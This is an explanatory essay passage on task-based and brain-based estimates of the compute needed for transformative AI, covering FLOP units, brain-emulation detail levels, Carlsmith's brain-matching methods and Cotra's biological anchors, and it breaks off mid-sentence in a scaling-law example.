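# Task-based and brain-based estimates of the compute and knowledge needed for transformative AI

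## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what it would take to build, but forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation and how much knowledge a machine would need to do most paid work. They can then estimate when someone could afford to meet those requirements. Some forecasters start from the human brain, since brains already do this work, and estimate how much computation it would take to simulate a brain, match it, or train a system of its size. Others start from the work and ask what workers know or which tasks make up their jobs.

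Expectations about the outcome differ widely. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US workers and staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of the Anthropic staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of the US workers. Some of that gap may reflect differences between their jobs rather than disagreement about AI, because everyone answered about their own work and few American workers have jobs like those at an AI company.

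### Computation, training and knowledge

The compute an AI needs can mean runtime compute, which a finished system uses while it works, or training compute, the total used once to produce the system. The knowledge the system stores is a third quantity. For a doctor, runtime compute corresponds to the thinking she does during a consultation, training compute to her years of study, and stored knowledge to what she remembers. But every new doctor has to go through medical school, whereas a developer can copy a trained model onto any number of machines without training it again.

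The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Adding 3.49 and 12.80 on a shop receipt is one FLOP. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP a machine performs per second, so a cashier who added one pair of prices every second would work at 1 FLOP/s. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. For example, a footnote in *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research organisation Epoch AI on its simulation of AI's economic effects, expands FLOP as operations "per second", although the paper elsewhere keeps amounts and rates separate.

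Getting from a speed to an amount takes one multiplication. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a year performs

10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. A person doing one calculation per second would need some 32 million years to do what the chip does in one second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) judged that this speed is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software.

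Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A £40,000 car, for example, costs four orders of magnitude more than a £4 coffee. A training run of 10^30 FLOP, a size that Epoch AI uses in a worked example, is about seven and a half orders of magnitude larger than the chip's yearly output. It would take roughly 32 million such chips running at full speed for a year.

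Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes fewer operations over time. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain since a stated base year. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the example that one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. On that assumption, a 2025 training run of 10^25 physical FLOP counts as 10^26 effective FLOP if the base year is 2020, but 10^25 if it is 2025, so readers need the base year to interpret the figure. Epoch AI cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. It also concedes that using one multiplier is a simplification, because an improvement may help more at some scales of compute than at others.

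Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, store what they learn in parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A network with more parameters generally needs more operations each time it runs, and therefore more runtime compute.

Knowledge is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty bits are enough to pick one object out of about a million. A network with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. That is the most information its parameters can store, and only some of it may be knowledge an employer would pay for. The number of bits can't be calculated from the number of FLOP/s, because a system can store a lot of information without doing any computation, as a library does. Carlsmith also treats memory as a separate resource from FLOP/s, and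 largely sets it aside.

Confusing these quantities has led to mistakes, or at least to overly optimistic forecasts. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, whose analyses Carlsmith calls classic, focused on when computer hardware would equal the brain, which is a question about runtime compute. Somebody still has to produce the software, and producing it by training means running the system many times. For example, AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philanthropist Karnofsky (2016) read a review of brain-equivalence estimates as implying that affordable computers might already have reached the brain's processing power, although no machine at the time could do most people's jobs.

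### Four places to look for evidence

Simulating a brain is the most literal approach. It assumes that a copy with enough of the right detail would do what the brain does, even if nobody understood why. Choosing which details to include is difficult, because simulating all of them would take enormous computing power and neuroscientists disagree about which can safely be left out.

A forecaster can also set aside copying the brain and ask only how much computation some machine, perhaps of a quite different design, would need to perform the same tasks. This assumes that the brain's capacity is a fair guide to what other designs need. Carlsmith illustrates the limits of this approach with a comparison. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge and know of only one bridge across the river. If you count its bricks, you learn that this many are enough, but not the minimum, which might be far lower.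 And if the old bridge is made of steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer. The brain is like the steel bridge in this respect. Even a perfect brick count would leave out the work of building the bridge, which corresponds to training the machine. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors tried to account for this by estimating the computation needed for training from quantities such as the brain's size.

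A different kind of estimate counts what workers know, in bits. This makes sense if knowledge is the scarce input. For example, a machine might be unable to run a particular warehouse because nobody has told it which supplier delivers late and which door sticks, and more computation would not help. Brain-based forecasts tend to treat computing power as the bottleneck instead. Karnofsky's later *Forecasting transformative AI*, which summarizes Cotra's method for lay readers, lists this assumption as one of the method's weak points. Training also takes researchers, experiments and some way of giving the AI a huge number of tries at the task, and he acknowledges that arranging those tries could be prohibitively difficult. If so, an accurate compute estimate could still lead to a forecast date that is far too early.

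The remaining approach is to list the tasks that people do and ask whether a machine can do each one, or what it would need to do it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, a list maintained by the US Department of Labor, and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. Unlike synapse counts, these evaluations are direct evidence about work, but only about text-based work. Anyone who adds up such a list assumes that work divides into separable tasks. This is plausible in Karnofsky's example of an AI that has learned to write a good next sentence and might write an essay by repeating that step. Davidson, whose analysis builds on task shares, acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, since new ones keep appearing and AI will add more.

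A list of tasks, however, contains no FLOP figures. To estimate the compute needed to automate the last and hardest task, a modeller must take a figure from another source, and the brain is an obvious one. Task-based and brain-based estimates are therefore less independent than they look.

### Transformative AI and full automation

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI. The rough one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the more detailed one, an AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that it can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over 50% of world wages. The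 third is that it is itself the technology driving the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. He notes that neither definition strictly implies the other.

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed in business. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. The comparison is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the fair objection that it is far from clear what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause such a change. Epoch AI moved the definition from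 actual effects to potential ones by counting AI that would precipitate such a change "if deployed widely", as quoted in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*.

Full automation is the point at which machines can perform essentially every economically relevant task, though the exact threshold again varies by author. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a lower threshold, requiring machines to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median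 person paid to do them. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, but he includes the cognitive parts of manual jobs, so he counts a plumber's work of making sense of what he sees but not the turning of the wrench.

Three imaginary systems show how far these thresholds can come apart.

| System | Transition on the scale of the industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | Able to do tasks earning over 50% of world wages (Karnofsky) | Able to do over 90% of tasks (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Able to do every task (Grace and colleagues) |
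|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up science enough to remake the economy, but can do no other job | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does 70% of tasks, earning 60% of world wages, and firms use it widely | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Can do everything better and more cheaply, but every government bans it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The terms also have inconsistent definitions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, which is full automation. "High-level machine intelligence" also has a weaker sense, cited by Karnofsky, meaning the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is sometimes defined by the work a system can do and sometimes by its cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines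 it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and does not mention jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system could fall short of that standard and still displace workers because it is cheap and runs at scale. A system could also match human cognition in areas where nobody pays for it.

Davidson also distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it. Automation requires enough running copies to replace everyone who does the task now, so it depends on runtime compute as well as training. Suppose one digital worker, meaning enough running AI to do as much of a task as one person, needed 10^15 FLOP/s. Replacing 100 million office workers would then take 100 million chips as fast as the H100, which would cost about $3 trillion at small-order prices (less if the chips also ran at night).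 A developer could therefore finish training a system that can do all office work and still be years away from replacing the people who do it.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues also asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, again as a matter of feasibility. In the 2023 answers, the date with a 50% chance was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Portfolio, the dates moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart, in a later round with answers from December 2024 that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

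In principle, an occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. The occupation question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them seem further off. Some respondents may have had physical work in mind, or may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and neither date deserves much trust, but the gap has appeared in every round of the survey since 2016. Respondents may see more in a job than its listed tasks. If they are right, a count of automatable tasks will overstate how much of the work machines can take over.

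## Compute needed to simulate a brain or to match what it does

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, and at each one it makes another neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. According to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), most estimates put the number of synapses at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. The compute needed depends on whether the aim is to simulate the brain or only to match what it does.

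### Simulating a brain in more and more detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, worked out what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a copy of it as software. They use "emulation" to mean a simulation that reproduces a system's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail, as well as its outward results. Its builders would need to know what the parts are, how they connect and how each part responds to its neighbours, but not how the brain works as a whole.

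Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail and give a computing requirement for eight of them.

| Level of detail | Items to keep track of | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
| Individual spikes | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^16 variables | 10,000 | 10^22 |
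| Chemicals used in metabolism and signalling | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| Positions of protein complexes in the cell | 10^21 states | 1 million | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Each requirement is the number of items, times the FLOP needed to update one item, times the updates per second. For individual spikes, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOP per update, which gives

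10^15 connections × 10 FLOP × 1,000 updates per second = 10^19 FLOP/s.

Their table has 10^18, a mismatch that Carlsmith also noticed. It hardly matters next to the gaps between the rows.

The compute needed rises so fast because a more detailed model has more items and often has to update them more frequently. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms into a neuron, open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a model that includes them has to take about 10,000 steps per second. Tracking where protein complexes sit in the cell multiplies the number of items by ten and the number of steps by a hundred. Every item has to be updated at every step, so the compute rises a thousandfold.

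Most of this detail may make no difference to what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom's hope for emulation rests on what they call scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on its small-scale workings. An engineer can predict a laser's output without following each atom in it, but nobody can do the same for turbulent water. If brains had no scale separation at any level, emulation would be infeasible.

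Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007. The consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and metabolic chemistry, which would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, or a thousand to ten billion chips as fast as the H100. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to include protein complexes. The poll was small and informal, and people who go to a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

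These are also requirements for copying a *particular* brain. One participant, John Fiala, thought individual spikes were the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person. Some of this detail may be irrelevant to automating work, since accounting software doesn't need an accountant's childhood memories.

### What simulations have managed so far

Two runs that Sandberg and Bostrom describe show how much the choice of neuron model affects the speed of a simulation. In 2006, researchers used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons with 11 billion synapses, representing 16 square centimetres of cortex. They used the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how currents through a neuron's membrane produce a spike. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. In 2007, another team used a far simpler neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich to simulate 8 million neurons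 with about 50 billion synapses. That simulation ran ten times slower than real time.

The first run also gives a rough idea of how much compute a whole-brain simulation would need in practice. The machine had a nominal capacity of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and would have had to be 5,942 times faster to run in real time, which is about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Scaling up from 22 million neurons to 100 billion gives about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. By Izhikevich's count, a basic Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs only about 1.2 million FLOP/s, so 100 billion of them should need about 10^17 FLOP/s. The gap is partly because the researchers split each neuron into six sections and used most of the compute on synapses. Some of it is probably due to processors sitting idle while waiting for data.

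Faster computers alone would not produce an emulation. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle. The map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one responds to the others.

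By 2025, researchers had reconstructed whole insect brains and built prototype models. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed two decades of this work in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation. They identified experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody had recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. They thought a faithful model was increasingly plausible for animals with under a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, potentially within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars.

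A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has roughly a million times as many as a fly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on what mapping the mouse brain's wiring alone would cost. Imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. The checking cost could fall a lot if software improves. Even so, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, emulating a human brain is probably still a few decades off. Anyone forecasting AI over a shorter period needs an estimate that doesn't depend on scanning a brain.

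### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith set out to estimate how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to match the brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, which he called mechanistic, functional, limit and communication. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The mechanistic method, to which he gives most weight, estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts, but only as far as they affect other parts. Whatever happens inside a neuron can influence behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends. A model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The total is then

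FLOP/s for synapses + FLOP/s for firing decisions + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signals.

The synapse term is itself a product:

synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire up to 100 times per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 times per second, mainly because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie in which neurons in the cortex firing an average of 1.8 times per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 times per second would use more than the whole body does. Recordings can give a misleadingly high rate because electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire.

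How much arithmetic does one spike at one synapse require? Carlsmith's low answer is a single FLOP. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, and a computer can represent that by adding one number to another. The numbers needn't be precise, either, and he guesses that 8 bits each would do. His high answer is 100 FLOP, because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP for that, and Carlsmith adds a margin for things he may have missed. The two ends of the range are

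10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The simulation must also compute firing decisions, which turn a neuron's inputs into spikes or silence. These can take significant compute even though neurons are much rarer than synapses. The computer does the synapse arithmetic only when a spike arrives, perhaps once per second or less, but it may have to check every neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second to see whether it fires. The compute needed for these checks depends heavily on the neuron model.

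| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Large artificial network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | about 10^10 | about 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more than is needed. He uses it for his high estimate, the first row for his low one and Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default. His range for firing decisions is therefore also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

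Learning is the least certain term because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. In artificial networks, the usual training method roughly doubles the compute needed for each pass, and several of the experts favoured a similar figure for the brain. Lennie's energy figures are loosely consistent with this. More than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, so if energy tracks computation, which it may not, less than half of the computation is left for learning and everything else. Carlsmith expects the remaining signals, such as slow-spreading chemicals, to add comparatively little.

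With middling values, the sum looks like this:

| Term | Assumption | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 spikes arriving per second, 1 FLOP each | 0.1 × 10^15 |
| Firing decisions | Izhikevich's model in 10^11 neurons | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Learning | Doubles the two terms above | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| Total | | 2.8 × 10^15 |

Firing decisions make up over 90% of the total before learning is included, although discussions of the brain's computing power usually start with synapses. Using the high value for every component would give about 4 × 10^17, somewhat above the 10^17 at which Carlsmith caps his range. He warns that he rounds aggressively.

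Overall, he judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, which is therefore close to the estimate from the mid-range assumptions. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence.

### Scaling up from one piece of the brain

The functional method avoids most of the biology. A forecaster picks a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, notes how much computation the computer uses, and scales up to the whole brain. The method combines task-based and brain-based estimation, since the FLOP figure comes from a machine performing a task and the scaling factor comes from anatomy.

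The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. From experience with computer vision, he estimated that a program would need about 10^9 calculations per second to do the retina's job. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to get 10^14 for the whole brain. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, made a similar estimate of 10^12 to 10^14. Ray Kurzweil based one of his estimates on a simulated patch of cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation used 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 100 billion neurons would need 10^15.

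The weak point of this method is that it is hard to tell when a program does everything the brain part does. Some recent models that predict the spikes of real retinal cells need far more compute than Moravec's programs. Carlsmith puts a group of these models at 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s *per cell*. About a million cells send signals from the retina to the brain, so even at the bottom of that range the retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s, and applying Moravec's scaling factor would give 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. These models may use more compute than necessary, or Moravec's programs may have left out much of what a retina does. It is also unclear whether the retina, which passes information almost entirely in one direction, is representative of the rest of the brain.

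In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, compared the brain with Google's systems for recognising images and translating text, and with a speech-recognition system called Deep Speech 2. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, if a speech recogniser needs 10^12 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker, and recognising speech takes up 1% of the brain, then the whole brain corresponds to 10^14 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

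His argument uses several tasks, so an error in one comparison doesn't necessarily undermine the others. But each comparison depends on the share of the brain that a task uses, which nobody can measure well. If speech recognition in the example took 0.01% of the brain, the answer would rise to 10^16. The comparison also requires the AI system to do the same job as the brain region, but a person listening to a friend notices sarcasm and worry as well as words. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight for reasons like these, though he takes estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

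### Ceilings from energy and communication

The limit method starts from the brain's power supply, about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information uses up a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most

20 W ÷ (3 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

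Sandberg did this calculation in 2016 with a smaller value for the minimum energy and got 1.6 × 10^22. The two answers agree at this level of precision.

Converting the ceiling into FLOP/s assumes that a computer would need no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith finds this sort of argument persuasive but not conclusive. The true figure is probably far below the ceiling, since cells are nowhere near perfectly efficient. One 1998 study he cites found that cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If that held for the whole brain, the ceiling would drop to about 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the mechanistic range.

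Under the communication method, the forecaster measures how fast information moves around the brain and estimates how much arithmetic a computer with the same traffic usually performs. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, put the brain's traffic at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 "traversed edges" per second, where one edge is one step along a connection. The few computers the group examined handled about 1.7 × 10^9 edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. A brain with the same ratio would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the group did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio, and there is little reason to expect it, because computer designers balance arithmetic and communication according to what chips cost, while brains evolved under other constraints. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly.

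### Why some estimates are ten million times higher than others

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is a conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need to run. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, in a sceptical forecast of transformative AI, use 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Spread over 100 billion neurons, Byrnes's figure is about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and theirs is between one billion and ten billion. Little of this gap comes from disagreement about the number of neurons or synapses. Even Carlsmith's full range of synapse counts and firing rates spans only a factor of 100, so most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what one neuron does and whether a machine must do it in the same way.

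The best evidence that matching a single neuron takes a lot of compute comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, shown in the last row of the neuron table above. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron from its inputs. This took a seven-layer network, which needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. When they removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the modelled neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. So most of the difficulty came from how that receptor makes inputs interact in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. If each of the brain's 100 billion neurons needed as much compute as the seven-layer network, the brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

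That is a serious result, but it doesn't show that the brain uses all this complexity. The network had to predict the modelled neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond, which may be much more exact than the brain needs. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network would probably be enough. Carlsmith adds that needing a powerful machine to predict something doesn't make that thing equally powerful. A hurricane, for example, can't do a supercomputer's work just because forecasting it takes a supercomputer.

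Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic and then an adviser on Carlsmith's project, suggested a reason to think that modeling dendrites adds little compute. Dendrites branch like a tree, so signals from separate branches can mix only where the branches join. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. Now suppose the inputs are split evenly among ten dendritic branches. Each branch adds its 100 inputs and applies a 10-FLOP step of its own, then the cell body adds the ten results and decides whether to fire. The total is 1,120, an increase of 11%. However, Carlsmith points out that the increase is this small only if every input is counted at every time step. His own estimate counts only the spikes that arrive, and updating 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond could multiply that much smaller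 total by 100 or more.

The same choice of what to count separates Carlsmith's estimate from Sandberg and Bostrom's. In their model of individual spikes, the computer updates every synapse 1,000 times per second, even when nothing happens there. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which he estimates happens at most once per second on average. That difference alone makes his estimate of the compute needed for synapses 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

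Existing chips are closer to the version that needs more compute. A graphics chip reaches its advertised speed when it multiplies full grids of numbers, but each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a grid representing brain wiring is mostly zeros. If the grid had ten entries for every real synapse and the chip processed the whole grid 100 times per second, then 10^14 synapses would take 10^17 FLOP/s. That is a thousand times Byrnes's bound, even if the neurons are simple. Carlsmith regards the wasted multiplications by zero as an engineering problem, and some chip designers are trying to skip them.

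Byrnes argues, more radically, that a programmer needn't reproduce the brain's wiring at all. The cortex arranges its neurons in small columns of about 100. If a column carries out one useful operation, software could perform that operation directly instead of simulating the 100 neurons. Something similar seems to happen in a circuit that helps locusts avoid collisions. The chemistry of one neuron there appears to carry out a multiplication, which a computer can do in a single step. Nobody knows whether human reasoning can be simplified to the same degree, because the operations that most brain circuits perform are still unknown.

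Secondhand figures in this literature also need checking. Carlsmith reports a 2006 estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski, based on tiny tubes inside cells, as 10^21 FLOP/s, while Sandberg and Bostrom report it as 10^28. Averaging published estimates would therefore be a poor way to settle the question. Carlsmith also notes that many of them share the same basic method, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too.

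I think the low estimates are better supported for the purpose of automating work, because simple models have predicted real neurons fairly well and the case for 10^21 depends heavily on a single kind of result. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a living cortical neuron to do something that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If one neuron could do this, the high estimates would look much more plausible, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it could. At $30,000 for a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware for each digital worker would cost about $3,000 under Byrnes's bound and $30 billion at 10^21 FLOP/s.

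## From the brain's operating compute to the cost of training

Training compute depends on how long a machine must learn as well as on how many operations it performs per second. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, 32 years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP, while 600 million years would take about 2 × 10^31. Running the system faster, or running many copies at once, shortens the training time but doesn't change the total number of operations.

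In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much learning a transformative model would need. She considered six biological anchors and gave each a probability of being roughly right. All six concern a single large model trained with 2020 algorithms that researchers have had a few years to adapt.

### One lifetime or the whole of evolution

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Cotra takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time a person needs to reach peak productivity:

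10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra doesn't expect a machine to learn with so little compute. Babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of faces, language and physics that a network has to acquire. Paul Christiano looked briefly at how human technology compares with nature's, and found that our devices tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make. Cotra multiplies the compute estimate by 1,000, a choice she calls "somewhat arbitrary", which gives a median of 10^27 FLOP.

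Cotra then adjusts for the amounts of compute that companies had already tried. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019 and did not transform the economy. She therefore rules out everything below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounts everything from there up to 10^27, which raises the median to 10^28.

For the evolution anchor, she adds up the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons, some 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor was a tiny creature like a nematode worm, performing about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

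10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's median for this anchor is also 10^41, although she thinks engineers could do better than natural selection. Evolution's populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can still starve in a drought. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than animal brains performed in one second, so if the computation evolution used were a good guide to what training requires, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish.

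However, 10^41 FLOP may be too low because it counts only the computation inside brains. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the environment, including the soil, the food and the rivals. For long training tasks in general, Cotra expects an environment to take much less compute than the agent in it. That is plausible for an agent that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, but she estimates only 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm's brain. Suppose the simulation updated 1,000 facts about each worm's surroundings 100 times per second, using one FLOP to update each fact. The surroundings would then take ten times as much compute as the worm's brain, and the total would be about 10^42 FLOP. A realistic simulation of the chemistry would take far more.

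Cotra acknowledges a similar gap, since simulating the DNA of early animals might take more compute than simulating their neurons. She did not subtract the compute that better engineering could save, partly to make up for omissions like this. She also gives a 90% chance that evolution's compute or less would be enough, provided developers have the data and environments they need. The 10^41 figure is therefore a reasonable guess at the computation in brains, but rerunning evolution could take more.

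### A neural network the size of a brain

Cotra gives 65% of her probability to three anchors that don't correspond to anything that happened in nature. She supposes that developers build a network about as fast as a brain and train it in the usual way. The training compute is then

F × H × K × P^α.

Here F is the model's runtime compute, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples (samples) a model of that size needs. H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience that goes into each sample.

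F and H use "subjective" seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. People read three or four words per second, so a language model that reads 3,000 words per second gets through almost 1,000 subjective seconds in one real second. With this unit, a model doesn't appear to need more compute just because it runs fast.

For the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, Cotra starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten because she expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient than natural ones. This gives a central value of 10^16 for F.

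Cotra estimates the number of parameters from how existing networks use theirs. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and Cotra thinks 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough to keep up with human speech and reactions. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, partly because researchers will try to limit the number of parameters so that they need less data. Dividing 10^16 FLOP per second by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is similar to the number of synapses in a brain and 3,000 times as many as in a network with 100 billion.

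The number of samples comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to how much data networks of different sizes have needed. In a worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. For the brain-sized model, this gives

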